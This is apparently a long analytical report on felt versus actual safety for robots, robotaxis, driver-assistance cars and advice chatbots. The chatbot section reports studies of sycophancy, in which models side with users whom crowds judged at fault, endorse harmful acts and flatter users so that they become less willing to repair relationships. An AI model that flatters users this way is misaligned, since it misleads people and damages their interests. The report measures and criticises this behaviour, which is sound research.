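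In Sarkar and colleagues' own experiment, participants built a toy racing car with a factory robot under time pressure. The robot failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions, did both, or made no mistakes. These differences had no significant effect on how competent or trustworthy participants found it. The researchers had expected people to react differently during a factory task than during a relaxed visit to a house, but the two experiments also used different robots and faults, so the setting may not explain the difference in results.

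In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when a robot contradicts a person's memory. They showed 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot tells someone at home that it is 4 pm and time for their medicine, but the person remembers the time as 5 pm. When asked what they would do in that person's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. The rest gave another answer or would not have taken the medicine.

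The researchers interpret this as a tendency to overtrust, but participants never learned which time was correct and had little information about the robot's performance. They may reasonably have thought a digital schedule was more reliable than a stranger's memory. They also had little reason to worry, since many medicines can be taken an hour early without harm. A stronger test would give the robot a known error rate and make its advice wrong in some of the videos.

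Participants gave different explanations for why the times differed. Of the 63 who thought the person had made a mistake, 87% followed the robot. Of the 35 who blamed the robot, 46% still followed it, as did 34% of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its settings. Some participants were thus willing to take medicine at a time they suspected was wrong.

Wang and colleagues also varied how much the robot explained. In some videos it only stated the time, and in others it gave details from its records. Half of the participants who saw the brief version blamed the person, compared with 22% of those who saw the detailed one. Among participants who chose one of the two times, 73% followed the robot after the brief version and 63% after the detailed one. This difference was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 25 percentage points, so the detailed explanation could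 have made people considerably more cautious or had no effect. The detailed explanation did not significantly change trust ratings, and the study did not measure felt safety.

### Posture and apologies

Changing how a robot looks or talks can change people's ratings more than it changes their behaviour. In *Safe Spot*, 21 people each walked 32 times past a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The "dominant" version trotted with straight legs and a raised arm, while the "submissive" version crawled with bent legs and a folded arm. Both had the same top speed of 0.5 metres per second and the same half-metre buffer around obstacles.

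Participants rated the submissive robot as safer, at 3.5 out of 5 against 3.2. This gap in ratings was as large as the one between crossing the robot's path and meeting it head-on in a narrow corridor. But there was no detectable difference in how close people came to the two versions. The estimated difference was under one centimetre, and its 95% interval excludes differences of more than about three centimetres. The corridor was only 1.2 metres wide, so people who wanted to keep further away had little room to do so.

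The robot's posture could also affect actual safety. One participant worried about touching the taller robot while swinging their arms, which could cause an injury. Another thought the lower robot was slower and would detect people in time. The two versions also walked differently, so the ratings may partly reflect these differences. To isolate the effect of appearance, researchers would have to change something like the robot's colour while keeping its gait and dimensions the same.

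The effect also varied between people, so a design that is reassuring on average may frighten some of them. Most of those who commented found the dominant robot more intimidating, but one thought the crouching robot looked like an animal about to pounce.

Speech had a clearer effect on trust in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, in which 54 people solved six shape puzzles with a robot. During three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it held a piece. After each failure, it either ignored the failure, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or explained the failure, apologised and corrected any misplaced or missed piece.

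Participants rated the robot's reliability, consistency, competence and skill, which measures trust rather than felt safety. Their average rating fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first one. When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, acknowledging the failure led to higher trust than ignoring it. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (z-values between 3.6 and 6.4), but z-values also depend on the precision of the estimates, so they don't show how many points trust rose. Acknowledgement made no significant difference when the robot froze.

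Trust was not significantly lower when the robot asked for help than when it explained and fixed the failure. Both acknowledgements also gave people useful information, whereas participants whose robot ignored its failure said they did not know what to do next. If a real robot dropped something heavy, a prompt warning could prevent an injury.

The experiment can't show whether acknowledgement improves actual safety, because the researchers chose only failures that could not hurt anyone. An evaluator could test this by counting how often people catch and correct the robot's failures, with and without a warning. The test should also include failures that the robot doesn't detect, because people who get used to hearing about every mistake may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

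### When felt safety and separation improve together

Felt safety and actual safety can also improve together. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration* (2015), Lasota and Shah had 20 people work beside a robot arm. The arm either followed standard paths or predicted where the person would move and planned around them. When it planned around them, the average distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater, and people finished the task 5.57% faster. They also reported feeling safer and more comfortable.

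The adaptive robot visibly reduced the hazard by moving out of people's way. That may explain why both measures improved, whereas participants in the virtual warehouse barely reacted to a faster robot on a straight path. Lasota and Shah measured separation, not injuries, but greater distance gives a robot more time to stop. The faster work suggests that people did not gain this distance by avoiding the task.

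### Fitting a hazard index to people's ratings

Some researchers want to combine the two kinds of safety in one number. *Integrating Perceptions* does this with the Generalized Safety Index, which raises the stopping-distance score from the section on measuring actual safety to a personal power, ρ:

GSI = score^ρ

Like the score, the index runs from 0 (least safe) to 1. To find each person's ρ, the researchers chose the value that made the index match that person's safety ratings as closely as possible, by minimising the sum of squared differences:

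Σ(ratingᵢ − GSIᵢ(ρ))²

The average ρ was 0.29 for the "casualties", whom the study's evacuation robot came to collect, and 0.97 for the bystanders, among whom the highest value was 2.87. The robot in the earlier example, two metres away and approaching at 1 m/s, scores 0.32 when ρ is 1. It scores 0.72 with the casualties' average ρ, 0.33 with the bystanders' average, and 0.04 with the highest bystander value. The robot, its speed and its distance are the same in every case, so the differences in score don't measure how likely it is to hit someone.

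The researchers take a low ρ as a sign that someone feels safe near the robot. But casualties had a lower average ρ than bystanders and also reported feeling less safe, at 4.23 out of 7 against 5.46. A likely reason is that the robot had to drive right up to the casualties, which lowered their raw scores, so a small ρ was needed to raise the index even to their lower ratings. If so, ρ measures the gap between a person's ratings and the distance formula rather than how safe the person feels.

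The fitted index can move in the opposite direction from the ratings. Each participant experienced every driving mode twice. Between the first and second trials, casualties' average safety rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, while their index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers conclude from the index that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe, but the casualties' own ratings suggest the reverse.

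The researchers describe fitting one ρ per person across all three driving modes. If ρ stayed the same in both trials, the index could fall only because the recorded distances or speeds became less favourable. Casualties would then have felt safer as the measured hazard slightly increased. That would be an important result, and combining the two measures in one index hides it.

The paper also reports that the fitted index correlated with participants' general safety ratings, at 0.51 for casualties and 0.45 for bystanders. This only weakly supports the index, because the researchers had already fitted it to the same people's answers to a similar question. A better test would fit ρ to some of a person's trials and use it to predict their ratings in the rest.

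The choice of ρ matters most if a robot uses it to decide how to move. The researchers suggest values below 1 for closer interaction with people who are already comfortable, although they kept ρ at 1 during the experiment and fitted it afterwards. A robot that followed this suggestion would come closest to the people who worried least, including those who underestimated the danger. It would be safer to set a minimum distance based on the robot's braking and the person's movement, and to use ratings only to increase it.

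Any such limit also has to suit the robot's body. The stopping-distance formula applies to robots that become less dangerous once they stop, but a humanoid that stops suddenly can fall over and hit someone beyond its stopping distance. None of the experiments described here used a two-legged robot or counted injuries, so they can't provide an injury rate for humanoids or for robots in homes.

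## Automated cars: robotaxis and driver assistance

Outsiders can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's robotaxis, whereas nobody has an injury rate for robots in homes. Federal rules require companies to report their driverless cars' crashes, and Waymo voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars have driven. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, used these crash reports and mileage figures to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

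### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

For their study, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 crash reports, covering July 2021 to December 2024, that companies had sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Many reports described the same event, because companies filed updates and because both the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had to report each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. They dropped two more because the descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

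Few people call the police about a scraped bumper, but robotaxi companies had to report one. A damage threshold in dollars would not have reliably excluded such minor crashes, because a light knock can break an expensive sensor on a robotaxi. The researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

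The analysis counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which makes robotaxis look worse. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of those happened with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

The threshold matters enormously. The study's own counts give these rates for Waymo's driverless cars:

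| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it counts all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, but only the human crashes reported to police. The other two rows rely on the researchers' reading of short crash descriptions that the companies wrote. The researchers couldn't apply the same test to human drivers, whose crash data came from police databases.

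Still, Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to dismiss 139 of the other 308 by mistake. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the researchers didn't make that many mistakes.

### Results by city and type of crash

Chance can't explain the overall gap, because the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs only from about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles.

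The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix (1.10 against 4.63) and 71% lower in Los Angeles. In San Francisco it was 35% lower (1.56 against 2.40), and the human rate is just above the interval for Waymo's rate (1.01 to 2.30). In Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two crashes.

More than half of Waymo's miles are in Phoenix, where the human crash figures have two weaknesses. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its records may include more minor crashes. Official estimates of human mileage in Phoenix also dropped sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error, and this raised the human crash rate to 5.55. Waymo's rate is still 74% lower than 4.21, the lowest human rate for any year in Phoenix.

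The result also holds after accounting for the mix of cities. If human drivers had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at the human rate for that city, they would have had about 192 crashes, three times Waymo's 64.

Waymo's advantage varied with the type of crash. Its cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the 95% interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so there may be no real difference.

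The researchers thought Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Comparing those ten with the human rate would be misleading, because that rate includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

At least 14 of the 64 crashes injured someone, a rate of 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers. The severity of another seven was unknown. If all of them caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be 0.42, still 72% lower than the human rate.

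Many of these cars were empty, which lowers the injury rate per mile without making a passenger any safer (see the section on measuring actual safety). Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. Of the 33 crashes with someone on board, 15 caused a known or possible injury to someone. If half of the 50 million miles also had passengers, the rate for occupied cars was roughly 0.6 per million miles. The rate for human drivers, counted the same way, is about 1.7. The share of empty miles may have been different in earlier years and other states, but it would have to be very different for the two rates to match.

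Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This may be because Waymo's cars spent more time on slow roads, where injuries are less likely. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark (41%, compared with 27% for human drivers). Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit or time of day, so the researchers couldn't adjust for either.

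### Gaps in the federal records

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes with any property damage. NHTSA's nationwide rule, introduced in 2021, at first covered any physical contact. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. If reported robotaxi crashes fall after that date, the new rule may be part of the reason.

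The rule doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the study could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to count, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is many or few. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later said Cruise had failed to report that crash fully. A passenger in another company's robotaxi therefore can't assume that Waymo's 68% applies.

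The reports are also hard to use. Companies black out parts of their descriptions, and sometimes the whole text. The injury categories don't match the ones police use. The data show that the automation was on within 30 seconds of a crash, but not who was driving at the moment of impact. They also don't distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only advises it.

Teoh and colleagues think that reading every crash description is unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report their miles each month by place and type of operation. They also want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash and standardise how companies describe damage.

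### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, over five times as many as the IIHS study covers. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about three compared with the 58 it would expect from human drivers.

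The larger mileage makes rare crashes easier to compare. The IIHS study had too few crashes with cyclists for a useful comparison, but Waymo now counts nine cyclist crashes that injured someone, compared with an expected 65.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but outsiders can check much of the work. The company uses the crash reports it files with NHTSA, lets anyone download the underlying data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The human benchmark deserves the closest look. Waymo raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The correction for unreported crashes can be undone by multiplying the benchmark by 0.68. All rates in this table are injury crashes per million miles:

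| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Benchmark without the correction | Human rate in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly all of the difference between the two human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the IIHS figure, most likely because the IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark reflects the streets its cars use, and dense districts generally have higher crash rates. Waymo's method is probably closer to a like-for-like comparison there, but it makes the company's 90% reduction for San Francisco depend heavily on a statistical adjustment.

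A test designed to be harsh on Waymo compares the company's own injury rates with the lower IIHS figures for human drivers. It counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for humans. Waymo's rate is still lower by 48% in San Francisco, 51% in Los Angeles, 59% in Phoenix and 64% in Austin.

This kind of comparison works only if both rates count the same thing. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's reports count its own vehicles, so the right benchmark is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad as it is.

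Waymo's figures and the police data both leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and a cyclist swerves into a parked van, the crash won't count against the robotaxi. The same would be true of a human driver's car, but robotaxis may cause such crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

Growth can also make a safer fleet look more dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as it added cars, but its crash rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Residents who see more crashes on the news can't easily tell that the cars are also driving more miles.

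Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures don't show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

### How safe Los Angeles residents think the cars are

The USC Schaeffer Center surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. It asked how safe they felt from accidents or injuries, and separately from harassment or crime, when using different forms of transport. The shares who answered "safe" or "very safe" were:

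| Form of transport | Safe from accidents or injuries | Safe from harassment or crime |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 9% | 23% |
| Uber or Lyft with a driver | 12% | 17% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Metro | 23% | 6% |

Private vehicles came first on both questions, with 27% of residents calling them safe from accidents. That was three times the share who said the same of driverless cars, although Waymo's cars crashed 71% less often than human drivers in the city. The three-point gap between driverless cars and Uber or Lyft was not statistically significant, so the survey doesn't show that people fear robotaxis more than other hired cars.

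The survey in Thomas and Sandlin's *Mobility & Sustainability Tracking Report, Waves 1-6* (2026) has a strong sample. The survey recruits people by post from randomly chosen addresses, lends tablets to those without internet access, and weights the answers to match the county's adults. In 2026, 71% of those invited completed it.

But the percentages depend greatly on the question. Thomas and Sandlin report that 77% of residents think private vehicles are safe, while only 27% of people in the same survey rated them safe from accidents or injuries. The 9% figure for driverless cars may therefore be low partly because the question set a high standard. It also counts only people who chose one of the two most favourable answers, so we can't tell from it how many of the other 91% thought the cars were dangerous.

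In YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, a quarter of Americans surveyed said they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 80% in a car with a human driver. The survey also found that 42% expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries. Asking about expected harm comes closer to testing calibration than asking how safe people would feel, and Waymo's record so far is evidence against an increase.

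Only 5% of the Los Angeles residents surveyed, about 64 people, had taken a driverless ride in the past year. If half of them called the cars safe, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points in either direction, too wide to conclude much about riders' views. Many of the other residents could not easily have tried one. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* notes that Waymo did not serve the San Fernando Valley, the San Gabriel Valley or most of the rest of the county.

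National surveys also find few riders. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports 5% of adults, and Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report about 7%. Surveying more riders would measure their feelings more precisely, but it wouldn't show that riding changes how people feel, because frightened people stay away. A city could test this by offering free rides to a random half of a survey panel and later comparing how safe the two halves feel, counting everyone whether or not they rode.

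The survey and the crash study also cover different periods and different people. The IIHS data end in 2024, over a year before the survey began. Waymo's figures, which run to June 2026, match the survey period better and show 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles, the smallest reduction among its five cities. The survey asked about safety while using the cars, but crash rates include harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Residents may also have been thinking about those other vehicles when they answered. The USC Schaeffer Center says it can't tell whether people distrust Waymo's technology or expect other drivers to react badly to it.

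More women felt safe from harassment in a driverless taxi (21%) than in one with a driver (13%). The difference was much smaller among men (25% and 23%). It is plausible that driverless taxis carry less risk of harassment, since there is no driver who could harass the passenger, but the survey measured only how safe people felt. Checking this would require the number of incidents per ride in both services, including harassment by people outside the car.

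Feeling safer from harassment doesn't necessarily make women prefer driverless cars. InsideEVs reports a survey in which 56% of women in Waymo's service areas, and 69% of women outside them, were more worried about the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers. Seeing the cars every day may reduce the worry, but Waymo chose which cities to enter, and the women there may already have been more open to the technology.

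### Cars that need a watchful driver

Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they drive themselves without supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which could do this anywhere, don't exist yet. The systems people can readily buy, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot, are Level 2. They steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

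The robotaxi results don't directly apply to cars with driver assistance, because their safety also depends on the driver, who is prone to the inattention and overtrust that IIHS warns about. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) cites research suggesting that driver assistance can make driving safer if people use it correctly. It also cites studies in which drivers often switched the systems off and so lost any benefit, or did other things while the car was driving and so were exposed to the systems' failures.

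Better technology can make drivers less attentive. The rate of dangerous events is roughly the rate at which the driver needs to step in, multiplied by the probability that the driver fails to do so. Suppose a car needs help once every 500 miles and its driver misses 1% of those moments. That gives one dangerous event per 50,000 miles. An improved version needs help only once every 5,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses 10%, so the rate is still one per 50,000 miles. The driver now gets a tenth as many scares and probably feels much safer, although the danger hasn't changed. This is a form of risk compensation in which people respond to a safer car by watching the road less, instead of by driving faster.

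A short test drive would miss this, because drivers need time to learn that the system rarely fails. An evaluator should record where drivers look and ask how much they trust the system, on the first day and again after several weeks, to see whether attention falls as trust rises. Drivers can't learn much about rare crashes from long uneventful use, as the example of 1,000 taxi rides showed, but they can still stop watching because of it.

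Crash rates for driver assistance are also easy to misread, because people choose when to use it. In an invented example, cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on city streets, whether or not the system is on. Drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways but only 30% of their unassisted ones. The overall crash rate is 1.3 per million miles with the system on and 3.1 with it off. The system prevents no crashes, but a manufacturer could use these figures to report that it cuts them by more than half.

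To avoid this, an evaluator can compare assisted and unassisted miles on the same kind of road, or compare all the miles driven by similar cars sold with and without the system. The second method also includes drivers who become careless after switching the system off. The evaluator should count crashes shortly after the driver takes over, since a driver who grabs the wheel a second before impact may have had no chance to avoid it.

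### Investigations of Tesla

Federal investigations can show how driver assistance fails, but not how often. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that involved driver assistance. One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports said the driver was using driver assistance, but a month later Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which investigators took as a sign that the software wasn't at fault.

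An evaluator looking for software faults can leave out a crash like this one. But a comparison of assisted driving with ordinary driving should include it if the system was on, because the crash rate for ordinary driving also includes crashes caused by pressing the wrong pedal.

A larger investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires constant supervision. Its name is a safety cue that may lead people to expect more than the system can do. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (October 2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports described 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

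These numbers justify an investigation, but they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. The 14 crashes are only those that came to the regulator's attention as possible violations by the software, so a rate based on them can't be meaningfully compared with the human rate. If each car had driven just 100 miles with the system on, for example, that rate would be about 0.05 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate, but it would leave out any other crashes. We would need the total number of crashes and the miles driven with the system on to tell whether these cars are safer or more dangerous than ordinary ones.

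Another case shows how a frightening fault may cause little measurable harm. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA spent four years investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, then closed the case because it had found little demonstrated hazard. Sudden braking on an empty road would alarm most people, and owners might have rated it among the car's worst faults in a survey. The braking could still lead some drivers to switch off a system that helps them elsewhere.

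### Whether preferences run against the crash evidence

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed about 2,000 American drivers each year from 2019 to 2025. Participants first watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis left out anyone who still understood little about them. Between 20% and 26% said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 2 car if cost were no barrier, and this share rose over time. Trust in Level 2 to avoid a crash also rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

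Since 2021 the survey has also asked which level people would feel safest having in a car they use regularly. More people now choose Level 2. But each person can pick only one level, so the change could mean either that people feel safer with Level 2 or that they feel less safe with the alternatives. The trust question is more informative because participants rate each level separately.

Another 316 drivers gave their preferences twice, about five years apart. More than half of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5 later chose a lower level. Some of this would happen by chance, since people who start at the top can only move down, but the net change across the group avoids that problem. The published percentages imply that support for Level 2 grew from 24% to about 32% of the group, while support for Levels 4 and 5 combined fell from 34% to about 25%. The group wasn't representative of the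 country, but its answers changed in the same direction as the larger survey's.

Comfort with robotaxis fell too, although the question was about taxis and ride-hailing cars with Level 5 technology, which nobody has built, rather than existing services like Waymo. Comfort with Level 5 trains rose over the same years, so people weren't simply turning against automation.

Public comfort with robotaxis fell during the years in which Waymo built up a record of fewer crashes than human drivers. People may have been judging the whole industry, including Cruise, and there is no published crash rate for other companies that could prove them wrong.

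Some public worries may also concern hazards that crash rates don't capture. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that news coverage has shaped opinion, and mentions reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through active police scenes. Passing a stopped school bus endangers children, but it usually doesn't cause a crash, so it doesn't appear in crash rates. An evaluation of robotaxis should count such violations per million miles alongside crashes. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

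It is harder to say whether the growing preference for Level 2 is a mistake. People trust these systems more, and every concern about Level 2 that the survey tracks has declined since 2019, including concern about overreliance, though 44% were still very or extremely concerned about that in 2025. The decline could reflect better technology, more experience with it, or the complacency that IIHS warns about. To find out which level is safer, researchers would need crash rates for Level 2 cars and robotaxis on the same streets, under the same reporting rules, including crashes caused by either the driver or the software.

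## Chatbots that give personal advice

Evaluators can count crashes because people broadly agree on what a crash is, but people agree much less about whether a man should have apologised to his sister or whether a nurse should leave her job. Many users now ask chatbots such questions. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

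Evaluators have no answer key for most of these questions, because good advice depends on what the user values and on facts that the chatbot hears from only one side. Even the outcome often doesn't show whether the advice was good. If a brother and sister never speak again, an apology might have prevented this or made no difference.

Users' ratings are a poor measure of actual safety, because people may like advice that harms them. Someone who treated a friend badly may enjoy hearing that he did nothing wrong, but lose the friend. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can also be hard to recognise in personal advice. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. The reply "You did what is right for you" contradicts the user's words but gives the answer the user was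 hoping for.

The studies below mainly asked participants to rate things other than felt safety, such as quality, trust and likeability. Luettgau and colleagues came closest to measuring felt safety by asking participants how safe the chatbot's advice was. After controlling for participants' other ratings, the researchers detected no link between this safety rating and whether participants followed the advice.

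### Substitutes for an answer key

One substitute is the opinion of a crowd. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models available in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users judge who was at fault. The top comment on every post said the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

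This figure is hard to interpret on its own. A model that guessed at random would also have sided with the poster about half the time, so the test can't distinguish flattery from poor judgment unless it includes posts where the crowd thought the poster was right. The researchers also asked only for a verdict, which isn't how chatbots normally give advice.

Their test on 3,027 general advice questions is more convincing. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted the lack of bins.

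The 48-point gap covers only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, because the grading software couldn't reliably tell neutral replies from implicit approval. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 replies were clear enough to count. In a third test, which also counted only clear replies, the models endorsed 47% of actions that the researchers considered harmful, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The widely quoted finding that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than humans appears to be the average of the three results, although the third has no human comparison.

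Experts are another substitute. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared chatbots' advice on well-being with the top-voted advice on Reddit. They ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Another paper used popular Reddit comments as the standard, but both results can be right, since a crowd may be good at spotting who behaved badly and less good at helping someone feel better. However, a flattering answer can also be warm, and experts may disagree with each other, as the psychiatrists did about chatbots' answers on mental health.

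### How agreement affects people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments to test how agreement affects users. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each person read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. The style of the reply was either neutral or like that of a close friend. In the second experiment, 801 people read replies in the neutral style, and the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply.

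In the third, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified.

Participants then rated how right they had been and how good the replies were. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows the differences in average ratings between people who got the agreeing replies and those who got the critical ones.

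| Experiment | People | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, two styles | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower | 9% higher |
| Imagined quarrel, human or AI label | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower | 15% higher |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower | 9% higher |

In the live chat, people also trusted the agreeing chatbot's capability 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

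These percentages depend on where the scale starts. In the live chat, the sense of being right was about one point higher on a scale from 1 to 7. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same difference would be an increase of about 33% instead of 25%. Evaluators should therefore also report the difference in points, which was half a point for willingness to repair.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the 25% is the gap between a chatbot that always took the user's side and one that always took the other side. The agreeing chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the critical one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. Asking people both before and after the chat how right they thought they were would show which chatbot had changed their minds.

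It is also unclear whether the chatbot misled people in the live chat. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit's verdict gives some reason to think that participants who felt more in the right were more mistaken, but nobody judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chat. Some of those participants may have done nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot may have talked them into apologies they didn't owe. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot's agreement can sway people, but not how often it leads them to a worse decision.

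The researchers also did not observe any harm. They measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised or lost a friend. Their closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants in the imagined quarrels wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. This difference is large, but participants risked nothing by apologising because the other person was imaginary.

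The friendly style had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship or how highly they rated the reply. This makes the problem harder than the one with the invented delivery robot, whose maker could improve the brakes that protected pedestrians and keep the friendly voice that pleased them. People liked the chatbot's agreement itself, which also made them less willing to apologise, so a company can't expect a warmer tone to make candid advice as well liked.

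Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a human had, but the reply influenced both groups equally. An evaluator who saw only the trust scores might have concluded that labelling the advice as AI-generated made people more careful.

Participants also had trouble recognising flattery. They described the chatbot as objective or fair about as often when it agreed with them as when it criticised them. One reason may be that the agreeing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and users are less likely to notice a missing argument than to object to a bad one.

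### Which real conversations users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* examines how common such problems are outside experiments. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of risk. A chatbot may distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that colleagues are spying on them. It may make value judgments for the user, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Or it may take over their actions, for example by writing messages to a girlfriend that the user sends word for word.

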